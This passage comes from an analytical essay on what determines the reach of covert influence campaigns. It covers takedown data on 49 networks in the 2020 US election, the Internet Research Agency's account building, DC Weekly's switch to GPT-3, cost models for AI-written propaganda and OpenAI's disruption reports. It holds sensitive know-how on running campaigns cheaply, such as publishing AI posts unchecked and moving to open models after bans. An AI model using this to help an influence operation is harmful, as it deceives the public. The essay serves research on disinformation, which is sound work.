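Crowding out, as in the flooding of #GenocideGames, can work even if the posts are off-topic and nobody responds to them. If ordinary users publish *o* posts on a topic and the campaign publishes *c*, the campaign's share of the conversation is *c* / (*c* + *o*). Against 1,000 ordinary posts, 1,000 campaign posts make up half of the total, 3,000 make up three-quarters and 9,000 make up 90 per cent. Volume therefore matters most in small conversations, such as a hashtag that only activists use.

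Pro-government bots in Russia are a larger-scale example. *How Pro-Regime Bots are Used in Russia to Demobilize Opposition*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that bots acting together can substantially shift the volume and sentiment of political tweets. How much of this shift a reader notices depends on how the platform sorts posts. Someone who reads the newest posts first sees the campaign's posts roughly in proportion to their share of all posts, whereas a list sorted by popularity would leave out most posts without engagement.

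Takedown datasets are poorly suited to measuring whether a campaign crowded out other posts, because they contain the campaign's posts but not the rest of the conversation. In this data, a campaign whose many posts got no likes looks like a failure even if it made other posts harder to find.

### How 49 networks reached Americans in 2020

The best evidence on reach comes from *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, a study by university and Meta researchers. The researchers had Meta's counts of the US adults who saw content from 49 deceptive networks between June 2020 and February 2021. Thirteen were political influence campaigns. The other 36 sought money, usually by posting about politics and other subjects to draw people to websites where the operators could profit from their clicks.

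On Facebook, the networks ran 4,101 accounts and published 81,729 posts that at least one US user saw. They reached at least 37 million people, or about 15 per cent of the US adults who used Facebook in that period. Three networks accounted for nearly 80 per cent of those people. Most people who were reached saw little of this content. Among study participants who saw any of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up on average 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

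| Network | Facebook posts | US viewers | Reached directly | Reached through outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (US) | 6,977 | 13,372,847 | 1,271,954 | 13,009,543 |
| Hijacked comedy page (Kosovo) | 771 | 10,462,923 | 3,637,708 | 7,654,095 |
| Links to an advertising site (Kosovo) | 6,199 | 9,650,461 | 467,164 | 9,398,804 |
| Links to copied news articles (Pakistan) | 9,382 | 2,414,650 | 2,262,807 | 192,216 |
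| Truthmedia (12 countries) | 15,273 | 2,013,226 | 1,588,943 | 744,785 |
| "Naval Gazing" (China) | 1,940 | 136,487 | 77,501 | 91,908 |
| Five political networks (Russia) | 6,636 | 51,591 | 17,791 | 36,788 |

The last two columns overlap because some people saw posts both ways. The Russian row is a sum, so it may count some people more than once.

Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the US nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran fake accounts posing as ordinary Americans. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly and 13.4 million in all, because Facebook users with no known connection to the firm reshared its posts. The median original post had five reshares and the average had 139, while one in 20 had about 482 or more. At that rate, 20 independent posts have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one that successful, about the same chance as 100,000 posts in the lottery example.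 An operator with such an audience therefore doesn't need a very large number of posts.

Meta told the researchers little about how it decided which accounts belonged to a network, so some of the "outsiders" could have been fake accounts that it missed. Such accounts are unlikely to explain much of the resharing, because about 1.7 million different US users reshared posts by the 13 political networks. Of those reshares, 98 per cent were of Rally Forge's posts.

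Advertising may also have helped Rally Forge. The firm spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertisements, though possibly over a longer period than the study covers. The viewer counts exclude people who saw only an advertisement. But Facebook recorded reshared advertisements as ordinary posts, so some reshare chains may have begun with an audience the firm paid for.

The Kosovo operators with the comedy page took over an audience that someone else had built. They reached 10.5 million people with about a ninth as many posts as Rally Forge, even though commenters pointed out that the page had been hacked. Most of what people saw from them had little to do with the election. Their network's most common topics were parenting and food, the other leading Kosovo network posted most often about religion and parenting, and neither had politics among its top five topics.

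A large direct audience did not guarantee many reshares. The Pakistani network reached more people directly than Rally Forge, but its direct viewers made about three reshares per 1,000 people, compared with 1,800 per 1,000 for Rally Forge. The Pakistani accounts posted links to copied news articles, while Rally Forge's accounts pretended to be Americans giving their own opinions. The difference could be due to the content, the people who followed each network, or both, and we can't tell which from totals for whole networks.

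The people who saw the networks' content were older and more conservative than the average US Facebook user, spent more time on the platform, and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. This was broadly true whether they saw the networks' posts directly or through a reshare, as one would expect if reshares mostly spread posts among similar people.

### Whether more posts meant more viewers

The study's supplementary tables list posts and viewers for each network. The researchers did not publish correlations between the two, so the ones here are calculated from those tables. Across all 49 networks, the rank correlation between Facebook posts and Facebook viewers is 0.69, where 1 would mean that a network with more posts always had more viewers and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. It is 0.86 for the 13 political networks and 0.74 for the 36 financial ones.

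Much of the correlation between posts and viewers comes from very small networks, which could hardly have reached a large audience with two or three posts. The post counts also leave out any post that no US user saw, so a network without US viewers automatically has a low count. Among the 33 networks with at least 100 posts, the correlation drops to 0.39.

| Compared across the 33 networks | Rank correlation |
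|---|---|
| Posts and all viewers | 0.39 |
| Posts and people reached directly | 0.35 |
| Posts and people reached through outsiders | 0.44 |
| People reached directly and people reached through outsiders | 0.74 |

The size of a network's direct audience predicted how many people it reached through outsiders much better than its number of posts did. This favours audience over volume as an explanation of reach, but a network gains direct viewers partly by posting, and partly by posting things that Facebook's ranking system recommends.

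Networks with similar volumes often had very different results. Two networks from North Macedonia published 866 and 958 Facebook posts, but the first reached about 13,600 people and the second 1.6 million.

The same 33 networks also allow a rough estimate of the volume elasticity for viewers instead of engagement. A line fitted to the logarithms of posts and viewers has a slope of 0.85, so a network with 1 per cent more posts had about 0.85 per cent more viewers on average. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5, which includes both increasing and steeply diminishing returns. The number of posts explains only 18 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of viewers. Meta had also deleted most of the data for two of the networks, so their totals are too low.

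Even a precise slope would not show what happens when one operator publishes more, because the networks also differed in language, target countries and account types, any of which could affect both volume and reach. Truthmedia, for example, published the most, but mostly in Chinese, which limited how many Americans could read its posts.

### Instagram

On Instagram, the 49 networks published 16,854 posts and reached about 3 million US adults. One network, from Mexico and Venezuela, reached 95 per cent of those people with 6,646 posts from 22 accounts. Its hashtags included #mexicanmemes and #blacklivesmatter. A Russian network called Fazze published almost as many posts, 5,853, but reached 2,269 people in the US, less than a thousandth as many. Its most common hashtags attacked AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, and much of its content was in Hindi or Spanish, so Americans may not have been its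 main target.

Each viewer saw the Mexican and Venezuelan posts about 24 times on average, but views were very unevenly distributed. On Instagram, 1 per cent of US users accounted for 96 per cent of all views of the networks' content, compared with 55 per cent on Facebook. Much of the posting on Instagram therefore reached the same people repeatedly.

Networks appeared to succeed on Instagram without outsiders' help partly because the researchers counted only views of the networks' original posts there and left out views of reshares. But users rarely reshared the posts. The leading Instagram network had about one reshare for every 5,700 views, compared with one for every nine views of Rally Forge's posts on Facebook. Even if the researchers had counted views of reshares, the indirect audience would probably have been much smaller than on Facebook.

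An operator therefore needs different skills on each platform. On Facebook, the leading networks published posts that people wanted to share. On Instagram, the leading network reached 2.8 million people through its own accounts, either because they followed those accounts or because Instagram recommended the posts to them. The study does not break down the total between these two routes.

### Experiments with the Facebook feed

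If the networks' posts spread through resharing, removing reshares from people's feeds should reduce the posts' reach. The researchers could test this with experiments that other members of the same project had run during the 2020 election. The experiments randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to a feed without reshares, a feed in chronological order, a feed with less content from like-minded sources, or the normal feed. Each altered feed was given to about 7,200 people, and 16,118 people had the normal one.

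| Feed | Fall in the share who saw any network content | Fall in the share who engaged with any |
|---|---|---|
| No reshares | 3.85 points (32%) | 0.94 points (39%) |
| Chronological | 3.35 points (28%) | 0.40 points (17%) |

The feed with less like-minded content made no detectable difference to either measure.

These results fit the view that resharing and ranking helped the networks. But people with the altered feeds also engaged less with everything on Facebook, and those with the chronological feed clearly saw fewer posts of all kinds. Showing that the networks depended on reshares more than other content did requires measuring network content as a proportion of everything people saw. The estimated changes in that proportion were small and not statistically significant.

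The feeds may still have affected the proportion, because the experiment had too little statistical power to detect a change as small as the researchers estimated. For the feed without reshares, the smallest change they could expect to detect was two to four times their estimates. Few participants had seen any of the networks' content, and most of what they saw came from two commercial networks.

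The experiment also removed reshares only from the participants' own feeds, so posts could still spread through resharing by other Facebook users. Removing reshares for all users would stop this spread and might reduce reach by much more than a third.

The researchers also used survey answers to look for effects on knowledge, trust in the election and partisan news reading. Only two networks had reached enough participants for this analysis, and both were commercial. People who saw or engaged with these networks' content differed from people who did not, but nearly all the differences disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior characteristics. Two of 12 associations remained, and both were so sensitive to unmeasured factors that the researchers warn against treating them as effects. They also warn against treating the other 10 results as proof of no effect.

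### The small reach of the state campaigns

The three networks that dominated Facebook were run by a US marketing firm and two businesses in Kosovo. None was a foreign government's campaign, so the figure of 37 million is weak evidence of how well state campaigns did.

The five Russian political networks together published 6,636 Facebook posts, almost as many as Rally Forge's 6,977, but they reached at most about 52,000 US users. Rally Forge reached about 259 times that number. Across Facebook and Instagram, each of the five reached between 1,817 and 29,738 people. Each network's median post had no reshares, and its posts averaged fewer than two. Two Iranian networks together reached about 2,600 people.

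The Internet Research Agency ran PeaceData, one of the Russian networks, through a few fake accounts that posed as the editors of a left-leaning news outlet and recruited real journalists to write its political articles. Even with professional writers, PeaceData reached only 15,497 Americans on Facebook, so better prose would not obviously have helped. But Meta removed PeaceData at the end of August 2020, about five weeks before it removed Rally Forge, and the operators might have found more readers in the final weeks of the election campaign.

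The Chinese network reached 136,487 people in the US, more than all the Russian ones combined. It posted mainly about maritime security in the Asia-Pacific, and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, was the most common language in outsiders' reshares of its posts. Its US viewers probably included people with ties to that country, and the count leaves out everyone it reached in Asia. Several of the Russian networks also aimed much of their work at other countries. The figures therefore show only that these campaigns reached few Americans.

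Russian campaigns have not always been this small, either. The researchers cite an estimate that the Internet Research Agency's content may have reached 126 million Facebook users over two years around the 2016 election. By 2020, Meta was looking for such networks more actively, and the operators had less time to build an audience before Meta removed their accounts. If that explains the difference, the main limit on the 2020 campaigns was how long their accounts stayed up.

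### How the Russian accounts built an audience

*Engaging with Others* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) traces how the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts gained followers between 2015 and 2017. It covers three types of account: right-wing personas, left-wing personas (many posing as Black activists) and "Hashtag Gamers", which took part in hashtag word games. Takedown files give only a final follower count, but a commercial monitoring service had recorded the counts as the accounts tweeted, and the researchers matched over 70 per cent of the tweets to these records.

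New accounts began by replying to prominent people in the communities the agency wanted them to join. Replies to outsiders made up about 15 per cent of a typical right-wing or left-wing account's early tweets and fell below 5 per cent within its first thousand. A new group of right-wing accounts, introduced in early 2016, went through the same stage that summer, after the older accounts had largely stopped replying to outsiders. This suggests that replying was a stage in building an account rather than a response to the news.

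The accounts then moved to a mix of about half original tweets and half retweets of outsiders, and their average number of followers grew steadily until the autumn of 2016. The median grew more slowly, especially for the left-wing accounts, so some accounts gained far more than others. Linvill and Warren did not compare the accounts with others that used a different mix, so their results can't show that replying and retweeting caused the growth. They do show that much of the accounts' activity was something other than publishing their own posts.

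In September and October 2016, the right-wing and left-wing accounts changed again. They tweeted much more, and over 90 per cent of their output was retweets of outsiders, a change the Hashtag Gamers never made. Between October and the following May they retweeted more than 100,000 different accounts, mostly small and unverified ones that shared the persona's politics. The researchers think the aim was to make real people with useful opinions more prominent.

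Retweets can distort estimates of the volume elasticity, which is how much engagement changes with posting volume. The largest rise in the agency's volume came from retweets, and likes on a retweet go to the original author. The operators were probably using retweets to increase other people's reach, which the agency's own engagement counts don't include. A researcher who counted every tweet would see volume rise sharply while engagement with the agency's accounts hardly changed, and might conclude that the extra posts were worthless.

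A language model can quickly write replies and original tweets, the main tools of the early stages. But the accounts needed more than a year to build their followings, and faster writing does not by itself make people follow an account sooner.

### Automated accounts

Polychronis and Kogan (2025), in *Do Bots Do It Better?*, compared automated and human-run accounts in state campaigns and found that the automated ones did worse on every measure of success. The automated accounts mostly supported a human workforce. If volume were the main reason for success, they should have done well, because they can post around the clock at almost no cost.

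However, the strongest predictor of success was whether an account mainly produced its own material or amplified other people's, rather than whether it was automated. Part of the bots' poor record may therefore come from the work that operators gave them. An account that exists to retweet others can do its job without attracting any followers, so its own success is a poor measure of how well it works.

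Automated accounts also don't necessarily use generative AI. An account can be automated with software that reposts on a schedule or software that writes a different reply to each person, and audiences could respond to these very differently. The finding is good evidence that low-effort posting alone did not produce success, but weaker evidence about accounts run by a language model.

It is fairer to judge a supporting account by how many fewer people would have seen the campaign's message without it. This is the account's causal influence on the network, and it can differ greatly from how much the account posts. An account that posts once can have a great deal of influence if it brings the story to a community that nobody else in the campaign could reach, while one with 10,000 posts has none if everyone who saw them would have seen the same story elsewhere.

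Estimating this influence requires a model of how the story would have spread without the account, and such models depend on assumptions about who influences whom. Two friends may share the same story because one saw it from the other, or because both follow the same news site. If a model treats the second case as the first, it overestimates the account's influence. The same problem affects the 2020 figures. Several of the commercial networks copied their articles from American news outlets, so some of the people they reached might have read the same articles anyway.

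### Why volume and audience are hard to separate

Successful accounts gain followers, and their operators have a reason to post more from them. Volume and audience then rise together, so anyone who simply compares posting volume with reach will attribute the effects of both to volume.

Suppose every post gets one reaction per 1,000 followers, however often the account posts. One account has 1,000 followers and publishes 10 posts a day, which get 10 reactions in total. Another has 10,000 followers, and its operator, encouraged by the response, publishes 50 posts a day, which get 500 reactions. The second account has five times the volume and 50 times the engagement, which implies an elasticity of about 2.4. The true elasticity is 1, because doubling either account's posts would double its reactions. The remaining tenfold difference in engagement comes from the second account's larger following.

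Holding followers constant removes this error but, as with content, leaves out the effect of any followers the posts attracted. The estimate then measures only what an extra post adds today. An operator planning a year-long campaign needs to know what a year of heavier posting would add, including any new followers.

Changes within one account are more informative than differences between accounts, especially if its operators were following a script instead of reacting to likes, as Ferrara found in seven campaigns. On 6 October 2016, many of the Russian accounts sharply raised their volume, regardless of their recent success. A change in engagement after that day could have come from the higher volume, but also from the accounts' simultaneous switch to retweets, the election a month later, or the release of emails belonging to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Linvill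 and Warren cite evidence that the operators chose the date in anticipation of that release.

A better test would use interruptions unrelated to the audience, such as a public holiday in the operators' country or a failure of their posting software. The followers would be almost the same the day before and the day after, so researchers could more safely attribute a fall in total engagement to the missing posts and estimate the short-run elasticity from its size. The test would not measure any effect that months of regular posting have on the number of followers.

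## Measuring what AI changed in real campaigns

When an operator starts using generative AI, its output may change within days while its audience stays about the same. If that date is known, researchers can therefore compare the campaign before and after it. The best example so far is DC Weekly, a fake American news site that Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied in *Generative propaganda* (2025).

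### DC Weekly before and after

A Russian operation used DC Weekly to launder false stories, publishing them on a site that looked independent so that other people could cite them. The site's journalists were fictional, and it helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about luxury yachts that Zelenskyy had supposedly bought. The invented stories were a tiny fraction of what the site published. The rest was news from other outlets, which the researchers think mainly served to make the site look real.

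The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. Until September, every article was copied word for word from one of a few sites, mainly the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. At most, the operators replaced the source's name with their own.

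On 20 September the wording became original. Searches for phrases from the new articles found nothing, yet many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as same-day stories from Fox News or Russian state media. One article from the first day contained a stray note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. Notes in other articles showed that the operators had asked for text that favoured Republicans or took a cynical tone about NATO. They also used the model to score source articles for importance, apparently to decide which ones to rewrite.

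After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier, busier period. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before 20 September, so a comparison with those months would have shown a larger increase. The published figures imply roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before the drop and 160 to 195 after the switch, depending on how far output fell during those two months.

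The increase is more likely to have come from a wider choice of source articles than from easier writing, because the operators had been copying articles, which takes almost no effort. They may have been running out of suitable ones, since a few partisan sites publish only so many stories. With AI, they could take a neutral report from any outlet, translate it if necessary and add the slant they wanted. Automatic selection may have helped too, but software can fetch and post articles without a language model, so some of the increase might have been possible without one.

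The subjects changed as well. Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They then calculated each article's entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 with 28 topics, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

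The researchers interpret this as greater breadth, but an average over articles measures only how many topics a typical article mixed. It would be 0 if each article dealt with one subject, even if the site covered hundreds. Results from a separate classifier show that coverage of guns, crime and international news increased between June and October 2023, while US domestic news decreased. The increases in guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Ukraine and Israel. This is good evidence that the mix of subjects changed, but the best evidence that it widened is the switch from a few partisan sites to general news outlets.

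### What the comparison leaves open

The study has no comparison site. Suppose that similar sites without AI published 1.5 times as much that autumn (an invented figure), perhaps because of the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October and the war that followed. AI would then explain a 1.6-fold increase (2.4 / 1.5). The researchers also found a significant, sudden jump in weekly output at the switch, which makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation. But the operators changed their sources at the same time, and they may have been rebuilding the site during the two-month drop. New staff or new software would have produced the same jump. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such internal changes.

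To find out whether the articles still persuaded people, the researchers ran an experiment with 880 Americans. They randomly chose 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Reading an article from either period increased agreement with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both cases and were no less willing to share the AI-written articles.

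Professional partisan writers had produced most of the copied articles, so matching them is impressive for a 2023 model. The result supports the view that AI can substitute for human writers, as did the experiment with emails to state legislators. But the study sampled only ten articles from each period, from a site that published thousands, and all 20 were about Ukraine. The researchers also gave participants the articles to read, whereas people online first have to come across an article and decide to open it.

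The study contains no real-world figures for visitors, likes or shares. Even with those figures, we would learn little about the effect of most of the extra articles, which were there to make the site look busy. If they helped the campaign, they did so by making the few invented stories more believable. A researcher could test this by comparing how far those stories spread before and after 20 September. But there were only about a dozen, so a single widely shared story, like the one about the yachts, could determine the result.

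### What AI saves on writing

Wack and colleagues could count DC Weekly's articles but didn't know what they cost to produce. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much money language models could save on short social media posts by assigning values to the variables in Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of human and machine writing.

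Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports about Russian troll farms. These figures give an average cost of 44 cents for a human-written post. Generating a post with AI cost about a cent. The least certain figure was how much faster a person can check a generated post than write one. Musser set it at 2 to 10 times, based partly on studies of programmers using AI.

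Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, using a model saved money on average once about a quarter of its posts were usable. When three-quarters were usable, it cut the cost of writing by about two-thirds, or more than $3 million over 10 million posts. Several states had published that many posts or could soon do so. The next table uses Musser's average values to show the source of the saving.

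| Method | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes every post | 44 cents |
| AI writes, a person checks, three-quarters are usable | 13 cents |
| The same, but generation is free | 12 cents |
| Generation is free and every post is usable | 9 cents |
| AI writes and nobody checks | 1 cent |

Falling model prices have made little difference to the cost of short posts because generation was already a small part of that cost in 2023, when GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much per word as GPT-4. Better models save somewhat more than lower prices do, because they produce fewer unusable posts. By far the largest further saving comes from publishing without a human check, which operators are more likely to risk as models become more reliable. Prices matter more for long articles and video, which require much more generation.

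Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, limit how much a company can raise propagandists' costs by banning them from its online model. Musser assumed that each ban would add half an hour to two hours of work for an operator, and that operators would switch to an open model once the bans became too expensive. If the open model is 90 per cent as reliable, the average values imply that bans can add only about a cent to the cost of each generated post before switching is cheaper. That limits the added cost to under $250,000 over 10 million posts. Without an open alternative, it could exceed $3 million for a very reliable model.

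At least one state organisation has taken this route. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Nobody knows whether the refusal made the campaign slower or worse.

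Musser models only the cost of content and notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more. Musser also assumes that people were writing the posts. Many posts from Egyptian and Saudi accounts in Twitter's archive were Quran passages posted automatically, so a language model would have saved nothing on them.

An operator at Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, used ChatGPT to draft plans for covert campaigns in Africa. The plans included local agents and large events, and the most ambitious had an annual budget of up to $600,000. If such a campaign needed 100,000 posts (an invented figure), writing them by hand would cost $44,000 at Musser's average of $0.44 a post, or about 7 per cent of that budget.

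### More content on websites, less on X

Graphika's review of AI-assisted campaigns found that they gained speed and scale, but their content was generally poor and drew little response from real audiences. CopyCop, a Russian operation that rewrites news articles with language models, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that was probably run from China, published AI-written summaries of articles from the state broadcaster CGTN. Some of its pictures still had CGTN's logo. During Moldova's election in September 2025, AI-generated cartoons and videos from Operation Undercut, a Russian campaign, drew engagement mainly from the campaign's own network.

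Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reach a similar conclusion about Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates European officials, journalists and researchers, often with AI-generated voices. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, it promoted a fake documentary with an imitation of Tom Cruise. It posts on Bluesky, Telegram, TikTok and X, and mostly fails to reach people outside its own network. Even large differences in engagement counts between these platforms would not show where its videos worked best, because the platforms recommend videos differently and fake reactions last longer on some than on others.

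These case studies don't measure how each campaign performed before it used AI. They are good evidence that AI-assisted campaigns can fail, but they can't show whether the same campaigns would have done even worse without AI.

On X, by contrast, Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russian accounts and doubled for the pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would while asleep.

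The contrast with DC Weekly may reflect different limits on volume for news sites and X accounts. A news site can publish nearly 200 articles a day and look normal, but an X account that posts that often looks like a bot. Operators on X may have judged that more posts would bring more suspensions. In that case, making text easier to produce would not raise their volume, and any uplift would have to come from more engagement per post or from accounts that last longer.

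Two Six didn't find a clear increase in engagement per post. It gives one range for all three years, in which the typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. That range is so wide that an account's engagement rate could improve seventeenfold and stay within it. The finding rules out a general breakthrough but not a substantial improvement from a very low level.

The contractor, Two Six, provides its full report only on request. It inferred which accounts were inauthentic using machine learning models with an average precision of 86 per cent and recall of 83 per cent. About 14 in every 100 accounts the models selected were therefore probably authentic, and the models missed about 17 in every 100 inauthentic accounts. Some of the wrongly selected accounts may belong to real people who support Russia or China. Two Six did not attribute the accounts to either government. It inferred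 the role of AI mostly from the growth in images and languages. Some images were plainly AI-generated, but operators can also copy pictures, and ordinary translation software easily handles six languages.

### OpenAI's reports and the Breakout Scale

AI companies can observe this more directly because they see what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI matches generated text to posts online, then rates each campaign on a six-point scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* for the Brookings Institution. A Category 1 campaign stays in one community on one platform. A Category 2 campaign reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category 3 campaign reaches both several platforms and several communities. In Category 4, mainstream media repeat the campaign's content, and in Category 5, prominent people such as celebrities or political candidates repeat it. Category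 6 campaigns call for violence or trigger a policy response or other concrete action.

The table covers campaigns from OpenAI's February report and three later reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). It uses OpenAI's names for the campaigns, except for the Burke Institute campaign, which is named after the fake think tank at its centre.

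| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (Argentina) | Articles and comments | Under ten engagements on typical Facebook posts; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell (Africa) | Articles and posts | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Rybar) | Posts and comments | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt | High 3 |
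| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting its website | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark (Latin America) | Mostly internal reports | False stories in news outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

The categories don't rank campaigns by engagement. Trolling Stone's typical Facebook posts had fewer than ten reactions, but it rates higher than Fish Food because it placed articles on news sites. The campaign supported an alleged cult leader, and OpenAI didn't link it to a state. No Bell also placed articles on news sites, under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who apparently doesn't exist. A model can write such an article in minutes, but an editor still has to accept it.

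A rating also doesn't measure what AI contributed. Dark Clark is the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators ran a fake research centre and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Antoniuk (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, and those documents may have mattered more than the number of posts.

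The Burke Institute also combined AI with older methods. Its operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copied from other people's work. They kept the copying that DC Weekly had given up, and used AI to try to attract visitors to the site, a problem that DC Weekly's extra articles didn't address. Typical posts still got few views.

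The Decoder noted that no campaign in an earlier OpenAI report rose above Category 2. The later ratings of 4 and 5 came from placing articles in news outlets and from a front organisation with real staff, methods that Russian operators used long before language models. For that reason, and because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, the higher ratings are not evidence that AI has made campaigns more effective.

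Fish Food comes closest to an experiment on audience size. A Rybar operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

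The comparison supports a large role for audience size. The first account had about 700 times as many followers and its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views, so followers alone could account for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale. However, OpenAI recorded the follower counts in January 2026, not when the accounts posted. AI wrote all six tweets, so its use can't explain any difference between them. To learn what AI added, OpenAI would need human-written tweets from the same accounts.

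The China-linked campaign against US data centres shows how little output alone can achieve. Its operators posed as ordinary Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images about rising electricity prices, attaching links to real news stories about the power grid. They also used AI to help with distribution, asking for code to automate logins and planning backup accounts, advertisements and tests of different topics. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout, which is consistent with the weak engagement that Linvill found after X's related announcement in August. OpenAI's commercial interest in data centres would give it a reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach rather than play it down.

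The Breakout Scale also misses some of the ways a campaign might use AI. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that want to go viral but not those that build relationships or join communities. It cites a commercial service that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disrupted in 2025. The service ran fake personas that promoted political views for clients. A persona that spends months talking to a few hundred people might influence them and still rate as Category 1. This is a fair criticism of using the scale to measure uplift, but it isn't evidence that such personas influence people.

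### Campaigns with large audiences

Some AI-assisted content has reached many people. A fake video from Storm-1516, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October 2026 and had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is probably far more views than almost any post in the 2022 midterm networks had.

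As with Storm-1516's other posts, nobody outside X can tell how many of the views were real, but the false claim spread far enough for chatbots to repeat it. How much AI added is less clear. Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024, and has long posted videos of fake whistleblowers. AI may have made the Talarico video cheaper or more convincing, but the group already had a method for spreading such stories.

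Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that promoted China, published more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voices. The network had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, an average of about 27,000 per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think inauthentic accounts wrote many of the comments on others. They saw a similar pattern, with views rising without likes or comments, on channels that used imitations of celebrities' voices to praise India. People may watch such videos without reacting, YouTube may play them automatically, or the operators may have bought views. The videos' actual reach depends on which explanation is right, and the public counts don't show that.

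Researchers also have to separate a state's own posts from copies by ordinary users. When thousands of people repeated the story about Zelenskyy's yachts, they were responding to the campaign, but reactions to their posts aren't counted in the engagement with the campaign's own accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found minimal engagement with CopyCop's posts, while VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported very high visibility. Both could be right if people mostly saw the stories through accounts the campaign didn't run.

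The reverse mistake is to credit a state with everything that looks like its work. During a war or an election, people with no connection to a government also make AI videos, for money, as jokes or out of conviction. If a state's account reposts a popular one, the original's views should be credited to whoever made it. If ordinary users copy a state's video, the campaign's effect includes only the people who would not otherwise have seen the claim. To establish which happened, researchers need to find the first copy and date the later ones, and they cannot do either from a platform's total view count.

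### How a campaign gets on the list

Researchers know that these campaigns used AI because they left visible signs of it. DC Weekly's articles contained stray notes, and many of Graphika's cases had broken text, stiff video presenters or prompts left in by mistake. An operator who edits carefully leaves fewer such signs. Users in Trolling Stone and No Bell had already begun to ask for text without em dashes, or to remove them, because readers associate them with ChatGPT.

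This kind of selection can make AI-assisted campaigns look much cruder than they are. If 50 of 100 such campaigns were crude and 50 were polished, and researchers recognised AI in 40 of the crude ones and 5 of the polished ones, 89 per cent of the known cases would be crude. These figures are invented, but the bias is likely to run in this direction as long as researchers recognise AI by the mistakes in a campaign.

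OpenAI's cases don't depend on operators making visible mistakes, but they include only people who used its models and were caught. The best-resourced operators have the most reason to run models on their own computers. The Chinese police user described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and the posts OpenAI found from the Takaichi campaign did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because that user edited reports with ChatGPT. The posts it found did badly, with single-digit views on YouTube, but they may not have been typical, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

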